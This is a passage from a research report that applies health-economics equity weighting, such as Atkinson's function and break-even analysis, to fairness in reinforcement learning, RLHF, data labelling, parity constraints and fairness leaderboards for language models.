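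Average results can also hide the problem from anyone testing a finished system, since the coin toss between A and B averages an equal (5, 5). *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) studies game-playing agents with a penalty for ethical violations. It explains that average results cannot distinguish a system trained to behave well in every episode from one trained to behave well on average. Testers therefore need the results of individual episodes.

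### When fixed weights stop being right

Atkinson's weights depend on people's health, which most health programmes change only slightly. Bowel cancer screening with the universal reminder adds an average of about 0.043 QALYs per person, or 16 days of full health. If men in the most deprived areas gained that much, their weight under Atkinson's function would fall by less than 1%, even with an epsilon of 10.95, so an analyst can treat the weight as constant.

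Training often moves outcomes much further. Suppose a chatbot scores 40 out of 100 with one group of users and 80 with another. At an epsilon of 3.5, a point for the first group is worth 11.3 times as much as a point for the second. If training raises the first group's score to 80 as well, a point should count equally for both groups. A system trained with the original weight would still take up to 11 points from the second group to gain one more for the first.

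A designer could avoid this by using the weights that will be right at the end of training, but these depend on the policy that training produces. *FairDICE* (2025) describes a method that searches for them during training. The method starts with a curved objective and finds the fixed weights that would lead to the same policy. Such weights exist only for policies that a weighted sum can select, so the method can't find any for C.

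### Three curved objectives

Researchers have mostly tried three objectives. Maximin maximises only the worst-off user's reward. The generalised Gini function ranks users from worst to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. Nash welfare multiplies everyone's rewards together. The table applies these objectives to three possible outcomes for two users, with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

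| Outcome | Maximin | Generalised Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (12, 1) | 1 | 4.3 | 12 |
| (30, 3) | 3 | 11.1 | 90 |

Maximin ranks the equal outcome first of the three, Nash welfare ranks it second, and the Gini function, with these weights, ranks it last.

Weng proposes three tests for a fair objective. It should treat users alike, improve when a better-off user gives something to a worse-off one without swapping places with them, and improve when someone gains and nobody loses. An equally weighted sum fails the second test because moving a unit from one user to another leaves the total unchanged. Maximin fails the third because its value stays the same when only users other than the worst off gain, and it can fail the second for the same reason.

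A stricter version of maximin breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off user. Weng points out that it still ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the Gini function includes both versions as special cases. Putting all the weight on the worst-off user gives ordinary maximin, and making the weights fall ever more steeply from one rank to the next gives the stricter version.

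Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, set four conditions and prove that only Nash welfare, or an objective that ranks policies identically, meets them all. Two match Weng's tests for equal treatment and for gains that harm nobody. Another requires the objective to change smoothly between policies. The fourth, which rules out the Gini function, requires that only proportional changes matter, so a 10% gain counts the same whoever receives it.

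This condition is useful in practice because, as Fan and colleagues note, doubling the scale of one user's rewards doesn't change which policy has the highest Nash welfare. But it also fixes how much inequality matters. Nash welfare ranks outcomes as Atkinson's function does with an epsilon of 1, well below the English estimates of 3.5 and 10.95. At 3.5, a 1% gain for men in the most deprived areas counts about 1.6 times as much as a 1% gain for men in the least deprived. Anyone who agrees with that extra weight should reject the condition, and with it the argument for Nash welfare.

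Training an AI system on a fairer objective need not make its average performance much worse. Weng trained a traffic-light controller on a simulated junction with eight lanes. Under the usual objective, which minimises the average wait, the average was 420.72 time steps. Under the Gini version of the objective, it was 427.05, about 1.5% longer, but the waiting was spread much more evenly across the lanes.

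### What training on a curve requires

Standard reinforcement learning estimates an action's value from the current situation and what may follow. With a curved objective, that value also depends on what each user has already received. Kim and colleagues therefore give the system a running total for each user and reward each action by how much it increases welfare.

Suppose welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the users' totals, which ranks outcomes the same way as Nash welfare. User 1 has 8 units and user 2 has 2. One more unit for user 1 adds ln(9 ÷ 8), or 0.12, while one more for user 2 adds ln(3 ÷ 2), or 0.41. The increases over an episode add up to its final welfare, so the designer can use ordinary training methods. However, the system must learn what to do for many more combinations of situation and running total.

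Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. When they trained it on actual outcomes, it served both groups in every episode. When they trained it on expected outcomes, it served only one group per episode but varied which one, much like the coin toss between A and B. In one situation where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the version trained on actual outcomes switched to the second group, while the version trained on expected outcomes stayed with the first. Taxis trained on objectives that combine the two standards showed a mix of both behaviours.

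The best policy can be very hard to find when fairness is judged on actual outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even in a small environment without chance events. Their proof uses a system that hands out items one at a time, each to a single user. Finding the best policy for this system would also solve the problem of dividing indivisible items fairly, which is known to be hard.

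The problem is easier when the objective uses expected outcomes, because the system can give each of two users a 50% chance of getting an item. Mandal and Gan show how to calculate the best policy efficiently for all three objectives when the designer knows how the environment works. If the system has to learn the policy by trial and error, the reward it loses while learning can grow exponentially with the number of users under Nash welfare, but not under the other two.

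These proofs concern the hardest cases and don't rule out useful approximations. Fan and colleagues' method produced higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum in two simulated environments. Ease of calculation is also a poor reason to judge a system by its expected outcomes, because the calculation is easier precisely when the system may leave somebody with nothing.

Chatbots are simpler in one respect, because each conversation usually serves one person. If every user had only one conversation, a designer could apply Atkinson's curve to each user's reward and average the results, with no need for running totals. If users return, this approach treats one person's good and bad conversations as if they belonged to two different people, so it penalises variation in one person's rewards as heavily as inequality between people.

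### Training chatbots for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method sorts users into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

The first experiment tested how well an ordinary pooled reward model predicts a minority's choices. GPT-4 made the choices while playing two groups of users with opposing preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, the model's accuracy for it fell to 42%, while accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

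They then trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often each version won for one pair of groups.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

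The researchers seem to have trained the maximin version on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. In that row, maximin gained eight points for the second group. With two other pairs of groups, its advantage over pooled training on equal groups was only one to three points. The test used 50 prompts, so differences that small may be noise.

An earlier experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, revealed little about trade-offs because both groups' preferences were easy to satisfy at once. The majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long text, and maximin produced text that was both positive and short.

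Maximin ignores every group except the worst off at each step. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) instead gives every group some weight and recalculates the weights throughout training so that they don't go out of date. The weights depend on a running average, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how well the chatbot has matched each group's opinions. A group that scores 0.1 lower than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and the weights even out as the gap closes.

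Srewa and colleagues trained three small language models to reproduce the opinions of people in different countries and of different groups of Americans. On the international questions, their adaptive method beat both simple averaging and maximin on the average result and on the result for the worst-off group. It improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% over averaging. But when the smallest model had to match Americans' opinions, maximin had the higher average, at 0.823 compared with 0.780 for the adaptive method. The targets were another model's estimates of what each group thinks, and the questions were multiple choice, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in open conversation.

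*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for each group. The guarantee limits how much better the best possible mix of responses could be for a group than the mix the chatbot has learned. With enough data, the method gives every group on a list the best bound possible for the whole population, even if the groups overlap. In tests with people's coffee ratings and with synthetic ratings, it reduced the shortfall for every group. The designer must name the groups in advance, and small groups require much more data.

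### Deciding whose preferences to check

Fairness weights can also help a developer decide which data to collect. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have an AI model predict which answer a person would prefer. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding which predictions to replace with human labels, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA).

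They define a person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error in the labels for that person, so perfect labels give a utility of 1. The objective is:

welfare = sum over people of weight × (utility + 0.5)^ρ ÷ ρ

The formula combines the two main methods in health economics. The weight is a direct equity weight, which the developer can raise for a chosen group. The parameter ρ (rho) sets the curvature and equals 1 − ε in Atkinson's function. In the main experiment, Ding and colleagues gave the chosen group a weight of 2 and set ρ at −5, equivalent to an ε of 6.

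Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility weakens the objective's seemingly strong aversion to inequality. In the African data, the average utility before any human labelling was 0.82, and for the worst-served tenth it was 0.77. At those levels, an improvement for someone in the worst-served tenth counts about 1.25 times as much as one for an average person. Being in the chosen group matters much more, because it doubles the value of an improvement.

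WAPA estimates how much each human label would improve welfare, picks the label with the largest gain, updates that person's utility and repeats. It uses three larger AI models to estimate where the original predictions are wrong. Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on simulated people from four regions, a tenth of whom they chose at random as the priority group. They replaced 20% of the predictions with "human" labels, which were synthetic preferences already stored in the dataset.

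They compared WAPA with five alternatives, including choosing labels at random, choosing those with the most uncertain predictions from the original model (entropy), and BAL-PM, an existing method that doesn't use welfare weights. The table gives average utility in the African data as percentages.

| Method | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
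| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| WAPA, equal weights and no curvature | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, weight of 2 and ρ of −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

WAPA beat all five alternatives for everyone, for the worst-served tenth and for the priority group in all four regions. But it did nearly as well with equal weights and no curvature, so most of its advantage came from finding wrong predictions. Adding both fairness settings, unequal weights and curvature, helped the priority group but left the worst-served tenth slightly worse off. The researchers had picked the priority group at random, so many of its members didn't need extra help.

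Doubling the group weight alone raised the priority group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but used more than a third of the labels on a tenth of the people. Adding curvature alone raised the utility of the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. Curvature helped more when combined with the group weight. It then recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-served tenth by limiting how many labels went to priority members who were already well served.

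Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With both fairness settings, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between a model trained only on predictions and one trained entirely on true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM and 40% to 49% for entropy. In absolute terms, WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was at most about half a point on average and 1.3 points for the worst-served tenth. Thirteen people who compared answers without knowing which method produced them also ranked WAPA above random selection and entropy.

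The fairness settings had almost no effect on the finished models. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues tried four combinations of settings, each measure of utility varied by no more than 0.13 points. One likely reason is that they used the weights only to choose labels. Training then gave every comparison the same weight, which could dilute any priority the developer had set.

### Asking the user instead

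A chatbot can also learn about a person's preferences during a conversation. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this with users who each belong to one of two groups with mostly opposite tastes. The chatbot can ask about some of the user's tastes and must guess the rest. The effort of answering a question cancels the benefit of one correct guess.

Suppose a chatbot has ten tastes to get right for each user, 80% of users belong to the majority, and each taste has a 10% chance of differing from what is typical of the user's group. If the chatbot asks nothing and assumes everyone is in the majority, majority users get an average of 9 points and minority users get 1. If it asks one question and uses the answer to guess the user's group, both groups average 7.38, so average utility falls only from 7.40 to 7.38. A designer who cares only about the total would prefer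 to ask nothing, but one with almost any aversion to inequality would ask.

### Helpfulness is not a person

Much of the research on curved rewards is not about fairness between people. Weng distinguishes systems whose separate rewards represent different users from those whose rewards represent different criteria, such as speed and energy use, though the mathematics can be identical.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve from economics to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Simply adding the two scores can give a very helpful but dangerous answer the same total as a fairly helpful, safe one. The paper therefore doubles the penalty for answers whose harmlessness score falls below a threshold, and uses a logarithm above it so that further gains count for less. It leaves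 the helpfulness score unchanged.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with this reward and with an ordinary sum, and had a larger model compare the results. Leaving out ties, the model trained with the curved reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. *GTAlign* (2025) similarly reports that multiplying scores for the "welfare" of the user and of the language model worked better than adding them, by an average of 7.2%.

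These results suggest that training on curved rewards is practical, but they are not evidence that it makes a system fairer to its users. A chatbot could balance helpfulness and harmlessness well on average and still do badly on both for one group of users.

The argument for a coin toss doesn't apply to criteria either. It relies on the idea that two patients may each deserve a chance of getting the kidney, and criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness don't deserve anything. A chatbot that gave dangerous answers half the time and useless ones the other half might look balanced on average, but it wouldn't give anyone a fair chance.

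## What happens when fairness in AI is a constraint or a separate score?

A designer who doesn't want to trade fairness against performance inside the reward can instead set a parity constraint, which limits how far some rate may differ between groups while the system learns to maximise something else. The designer can also leave training alone and publish a fairness score for the finished system. Neither method requires anyone to choose an equity weight. But a stricter constraint can leave every group worse off, and a fairness score can improve while results get worse for every group.

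### How a parity constraint works

The designer first chooses which rate to compare. Demographic parity compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision, such as a loan. Equal opportunity compares recall, the share of real cases that the system finds in each group, such as the share of cancers it detects. The designer then sets a tolerance and looks for the most accurate model that satisfies:

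size of (rate in group 1 − rate in group 2) ≤ tolerance

A tolerance of zero requires equal rates. A tolerance wider than the gap that the most accurate model would have anyway changes nothing.

The constraint limits only the gap between groups, so very different outcomes can satisfy it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that a lender achieves demographic parity by approving everyone, nobody, or the same percentage of each group. Accuracy determines which of these outcomes training produces, and it may have little to do with what applicants gain.

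Suppose a lender can choose between three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 83% | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| C | 80% | 50% | 46% | 4 points |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender uses model A. If a regulator tightens the tolerance to 6 points, the lender switches to B, because B is more accurate than C. Both groups then get fewer loans and the lender makes more mistakes. If the regulator tightens it again, to 4 points, the lender has to use C, and group 2 does better than under A.

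Hu and Chen prove that this can happen with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between approvals and refusals. As the tolerance shrinks, the boundary moves, and sometimes the next applicant it crosses loses an approval while nobody gains one. Each group's approvals can therefore rise and fall repeatedly as the constraint gets stricter. Over some ranges, tightening the constraint changes nobody's decision but makes the model do worse on its training objective. In real data about American adults, they also found cases where a stricter constraint made some party worse off and nobody better off. Someone who always prefers the model with the smaller gap will sometimes choose one that everyone involved would reject.

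The proof assumes that approval is always good for the applicant. A borrower who can't repay may be better off without the loan, so a fall in approvals overstates the harm in some cases.

A constraint also involves weights. In Hu and Chen's setting, a constraint that affects the result is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training objective for the gap, and the tolerance determines the size of the penalty. They show how to calculate this "shadow price", which is the improvement in the training objective from loosening the constraint slightly. Health economists do something similar when they calculate how much health is lost by meeting a fairness condition. But the shadow price measures only the lender's loss, not what happens to the applicants.

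### Missing cancers to close a gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that methods for enforcing parity often level down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. In numbers invented for this report, the system finds 90% of future cancers in white patients and 75% in Black patients.

The developer can find more cancers in Black patients by reclassifying those with the least certain "low risk" predictions as high risk, but this also sends more healthy people for scans. Suppose recall for Black patients reaches 82% before the false alarms become unacceptable. The gap is now 8 points, and the developer can close it only by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. The system then misses another 80 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and it finds no more cancers in Black patients.

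Training software can produce this result without anyone intending it. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly on average, because the prediction was quite likely to be wrong anyway. Software can therefore close a gap with less loss of accuracy by changing uncertain predictions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing more confident predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and others that the two-sided approach loses the least accuracy when the model's confidence is well calibrated.

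They found the same pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They enforced parity on income and credit data using the toolkits' own tutorial examples, with small changes to the Fairlearn one. Each time, results improved for the worse-served group and declined for the better-served group. They also cite a study of image classifiers by Dominik Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group.

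Mittelstadt and colleagues used the income data to test separately whether the losses were avoidable, which the toolkit results alone don't show. They raised women's rate of favourable predictions as much as ordinary demographic parity would have, without changing men's rate, and kept more accuracy than that method did. The decline for men under the ordinary method therefore hadn't contributed to the improvement for women. The test used the same data that the models were fitted to, so the result may be less clear for new cases.

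Developers can easily miss such losses because they often report only the difference between two groups' rates. A gap that falls from 15 points to zero looks the same whether results improved for the worse-served group or worsened for the better-served one.

### A minimum instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group. If the cancer system must find at least 80% of future cases in each group, recall of 90% in one group and 82% in the other satisfies the rule, and missing more cancers in white patients would not help the system meet it.

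Somebody still has to choose the minimum. A higher minimum usually reduces accuracy, and a developer could meet almost any minimum for recall by labelling everyone high risk. Once every group is above the minimum, the rule allows any gap between them, such as recall of 81% in one group and 99% in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that the right level depends on the case, and want people to debate it openly rather than choose whatever is mathematically convenient.

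A minimum rate is harder to apply when the favourable decision uses up something scarce. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, extra scans for Black patients have to come from other patients. Any scans that White patients lose go to someone else, so this isn't levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that fairness software usually has no information about how much of the resource is available. The developer has to supply that limit and decide whose cases should get lower priority.

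Chen and Hooker (2022) go further in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* and would stop treating parity as the goal. They argue that people object to biased lending largely because it harms those who are already disadvantaged, so a bank should maximise a social welfare function that accounts for how much each applicant gains. Such a function need not reward levelling down, but the bank has to decide how much weight to give inequality.

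### Equality for its own sake

Some people would accept the loss to white patients because they value equality in itself. Kuppler and others, whose paper Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, take this view of prediction errors, arguing that nobody obviously deserves a higher risk of error than anyone else. The argument works well if a system will make a fixed number of errors and someone has to bear them. It is less persuasive when the developer adds errors to make the rates equal, since nobody deserves those either.

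Unequal treatment can also insult a person, whatever material harm it does. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about pension benefits that wives could claim and husbands couldn't, the US Supreme Court treated the stigma of discrimination as an injury distinct from the lost money. On that reasoning, taking the benefit away from women can remedy the wrong just as extending it to men can.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that levelling down can be an insult too. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its swimming pools, it closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access, since neither group had a city pool to use, but the city had made clear that it would rather have no pools than shared ones.

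They do accept levelling down as a temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly make a model worse for its best-served users, or withhold it, to force an employer to pay for one that works for everybody. This defence depends on a plan to improve matters later, which is missing when software enforces parity automatically.

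Equal treatment seems a better reason for parity when the decision itself implies a judgment about someone's standing, as when police software picks people to stop and search. It is a poor reason for missing cancers, because patients want the system to find their illness, and missing a white patient's cancer does not give a Black patient more dignity.

### A score that multiplies fairness by efficiency

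Developers who leave fairness out of training can still measure it afterwards. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, ranked 20 language models by how they shared out work. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned tasks, one at a time, to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of varying ability. A worker earned a commission for every task it received, even if it failed, so the number of tasks stood for its welfare. Each model did this for 63 sets of 50 tasks.

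Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, so it was 1 if everyone received the same number of tasks. With 12 workers, sharing all the work equally among three of them gives a fairness of 0.25, and sharing it among seven gives 0.58. The overall score was:

score = fairness × efficiency

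Shi and colleagues also tested some simple rules. The efficiency rule chose workers from those with the best record of correct answers for their cost. The fairness rule gave each task to the worker who had received the fewest so far, and broke ties by efficiency. The table shows these rules, random allocation and three of the models.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
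| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5 High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that an allocator couldn't score well by pursuing one at the expense of the other. Yet the efficiency rule, which sacrifices fairness for efficiency, still outscores all 20 models. It has less than half of DeepSeek-V3's fairness but more than twice its efficiency, and when the two are multiplied, the higher efficiency makes up for the lower fairness. Random allocation also outscores 15 of the 20 models, although it isn't designed to balance the two measures.

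The product can also hide a large change in behaviour. When Shi and colleagues offered the model Hunyuan-TurboS a reward for sharing work equally, its fairness rose from 0.449 to 0.624 and its efficiency fell from 69.45 to 48.21, but its score only fell from 28.06 to 27.63.

Small differences in the score are not reliable either. Multiplying the published averages gives DeepSeek-V3 32.0 and the efficiency rule 30.5, which reverses their order. Claude Sonnet 4 would get 33.8 and rise from fifth among the models to first. The published scores are probably averages of products calculated separately for each set of tasks, which can differ from the product of the averages. Another table in the same paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 30.22, which is higher than DeepSeek-V3's published score.

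Multiplying an average by a measure of equality is reasonable in principle. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent can be written that way, and both of its parts describe people's health. On the leaderboard, however, fairness describes how many tasks the workers receive and efficiency describes how cheaply they answer questions, so the product doesn't measure the workers' welfare.

The formula can therefore reward levelling down. Suppose one worker has ten tasks and another has two, and every task succeeds at the same cost. If the mayor takes eight tasks from the first worker and gives them to nobody, efficiency stays the same, fairness rises from 0.67 to 1, and the score rises by half, even though the second worker has gained nothing. The leaderboard's fixed list of tasks prevents this, but an evaluation that borrowed the formula might not. Newer models have since replaced all 20 on the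 leaderboard, but that doesn't affect these scoring problems.

### Equal scores at any level

Other researchers measure fairness with an index of how similar the groups' scores are. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, calculate one for each survey question and average the results:

fairness index = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores ÷ their average)²)

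If every group has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the index is 1, however low that score is. Two groups that both score 0.2 get the maximum index of 1, while two groups that score 0.8 and 0.9 get 0.997.

Later work by Srewa and colleagues on APPA, the adaptive training method, shows how this can affect real results. They asked small language models to rank survey answers as people in different countries would, and tested each model before and after fine-tuning it on the most common answer to each question.

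| Model | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 0.827 | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 0.831 | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 0.846 | 0.363 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 0.824 | 0.461 | 0.450 |

Fine-tuning made Gemma much worse on average and for the worst-served country, yet its fairness index went up slightly. It made Llama much better on both measures, and its index went down. The changes in the index are small and could be due to chance. But someone who used the index alone to choose between versions would have picked the worse one both times.

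Reporting the worst-served group's score avoids this mistake, because that score can't rise if every group does worse. But like maximin, it doesn't reflect improvements for any other group. When Srewa and colleagues trained Llama to match the opinions of different groups of Americans, the worst-served group scored 0.294 under maximin and 0.285 under their adaptive method. The average was 0.434 under maximin and 0.499 under the adaptive method. Choosing by the worst-served group alone would therefore raise the lowest score by 0.009 but lower the average by 0.065. The lowest of many groups' scores also depends partly on luck, especially if some groups are small.

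Both of the team's studies report the index, the average and the worst-served group's score side by side, so readers can see these conflicts. Ding and colleagues did much the same for WAPA. These tables show what a reader would give up by choosing one version, though none of them establishes which is best.

Separate columns also make errors easier to find. According to the text of the 2025 study, the adaptive method scores about 0.61 for the worst-served group on one ranking measure, the highest of the four methods. But in the study's table, 0.61 is the method's average score. Its score for the worst-served group is 0.45, lower than the 0.47 for simple averaging.

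### The leaderboard on an equity-efficiency plane

Shi and colleagues plot fairness against efficiency but rank the models by the product of the two. The calculations below instead apply the equity-efficiency plane and break-even analysis from health economics to the leaderboard's published averages. They are an illustration devised for this report, not an established practice in AI evaluation.

With random allocation at the centre of the plane, the results are:

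| Allocator | Change in fairness | Change in efficiency | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | +0.142 | +5.10 | Upper right (better on both) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.223 | +20.09 | Upper left (more efficient, less fair) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.327 | +35.13 | Upper left |
| Efficiency rule | −0.567 | +88.39 | Upper left |

All 20 models are in the upper left, so each is more efficient but produces more inequality than the comparator. If the fairness rule is the comparator instead, 19 of them stay there. Grok 4 moves to the lower left because it is both less fair and less efficient than the rule.

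Fifteen of the 20 models can be ruled out without deciding how much fairness matters, because each is worse on both measures than some other model. The remaining five are Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Hunyuan-TurboS, which also have the five highest published scores. The product therefore gives a sensible shortlist, but it is much less useful for choosing between those five or for comparing them with the simple rules.

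A break-even analysis needs a parameter for the importance of fairness. One option is to raise fairness to a power, a:

adjusted score = efficiency × fairnessᵃ

If a is 0, fairness doesn't matter, and if a is 1, the formula is the leaderboard's own. DeepSeek-V3 ties with the efficiency rule when:

a = ln(122.19 ÷ 53.89) ÷ ln(0.594 ÷ 0.250) = 0.95

The leaderboard's exponent of 1 is very close to this break-even point, which helps explain why the order of the two depends on the averaging method. The exponent means little to most readers, but the trade-off it implies is easier to judge. Preferring DeepSeek-V3 means giving up 56% of the efficiency rule's correct answers per unit of cost to spread the work as if among seven workers instead of three.

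Adding the fairness rule changes the result. As a rises, the fairness rule overtakes the efficiency rule at about 0.85, before DeepSeek-V3 does. The efficiency rule is therefore best below 0.85 and the fairness rule above it, and DeepSeek-V3 is never the best. Claude Sonnet 4 almost exactly ties with both rules at 0.85 and loses to one of them at any value clearly above or below it. Pandya and colleagues warned about this problem with pairwise comparisons.

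Neither a fairness constraint nor a separate fairness score can show from published averages that an allocator picks its rule at random, so an evaluator would also need the results for each set of tasks. Suppose an allocator tosses a weighted coin before each set, and uses the fairness rule 55% of the time and the efficiency rule 45% of the time. Its expected fairness is 0.640 and its expected efficiency is 76.4. Both are higher than the best scores on the leaderboard, which are 0.637 for fairness (Kimi-K2) and 69.46 for efficiency (Hunyuan-TurboS). But in nearly half of the sets, most workers would get little or no work.

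## Where does the comparison between health care and AI break down?

Health economics methods assume that an analyst can say how much each person gains, which groups they belong to and who bears the cost, and that somebody has the authority to choose the weights. The designer of an AI system often can't assume any of this. Training also searches a huge range of possible behaviour for whatever raises the score, which no health committee does.

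### A common unit of benefit

Health economists can add up QALYs across patients because they have agreed to treat them as comparable. Every patient's scale has the same two fixed points, dead and in full health. This convention gives an equity weight of 2 a definite meaning, even though nobody discovered that a year in full health is equally good for everyone.

People's choices between pairs of answers come with no fixed points. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains that multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number leaves that person's ranking of the options unchanged. The group's total can still change. Suppose a chatbot must choose one style of answer for two users, Ana and Ben:

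| | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, multiplied by 3 | 3 | 6 |
| New total | 6 | 7 |

Ben prefers the detailed answer on both scales, so we can't tell from his ranking which scale is right. For the two answers to tie, he would need an equity weight of 2 on the original scale but only two-thirds on the larger one.

Atkinson's function also requires a known zero point, because its weights depend on how well off each person already is. If Ben's utilities were 11 and 12 instead of 1 and 2, he would make the same choices. But with an epsilon of 1, a small gain to someone at 11 counts one-eleventh as much as the same gain to someone at 1. Rawat demonstrates the problem with the decision to keep or replace an engine. Preference data recover the difference in reward between the two options, but the estimated level of reward is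 0.76 too low when mileage is low and 0.10 too high when mileage is high.

Comparisons of answers can even fail to show which of two chatbots one person would prefer. Suppose one chatbot gives better medical advice and the other tells better jokes. The person's choice between answers to each request doesn't show how much more the medical advice matters to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of case to prove that no training method can always find a person's preferred model from such comparisons alone.

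The statistical model behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more, so it seems to offer a scale for how much they care. Under this model, someone with a utility gap of 1 between two answers picks the better one 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 3 picks it 95% of the time. A developer could therefore estimate Ben's gap by asking him the same question many times, but developers rarely have the data to do so. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user on average. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because a user who reads carelessly will seem to care less than one who reads closely, even if both would gain the same amount.

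If each person makes only one comparison, a divided population looks the same as an undecided one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this matters for fairness. If one answer gives everyone a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the totals are equal, but an inequality-averse objective should rank the first higher. Two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the different types of user if their preferences have a suitably simple structure.

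Pooling everyone's choices also biases the result in a predictable way. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, under a simplifying assumption about the comparisons, RLHF weights each person's utilities by the variance of their choices. Someone who picks one answer 60% of the time has a variance of 0.24, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of 0.01, so the first person gets about 24 times the weight. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer answer B by 10 units. RLHF chooses A, although this lowers average utility by 2.3 units compared with B.

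Aouad and colleagues propose a different training loss that recovers the average person's ranking if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The new loss would not help the 30% in this example, because their preferences make the distribution lopsided and slightly more than half of all choices still favour A.

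QALYs rest on a convention too, so perhaps AI developers only need to adopt one. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) supports this view by proving that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. A developer could, for example, score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1 or, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* suggests, measure benefit by what people would pay.

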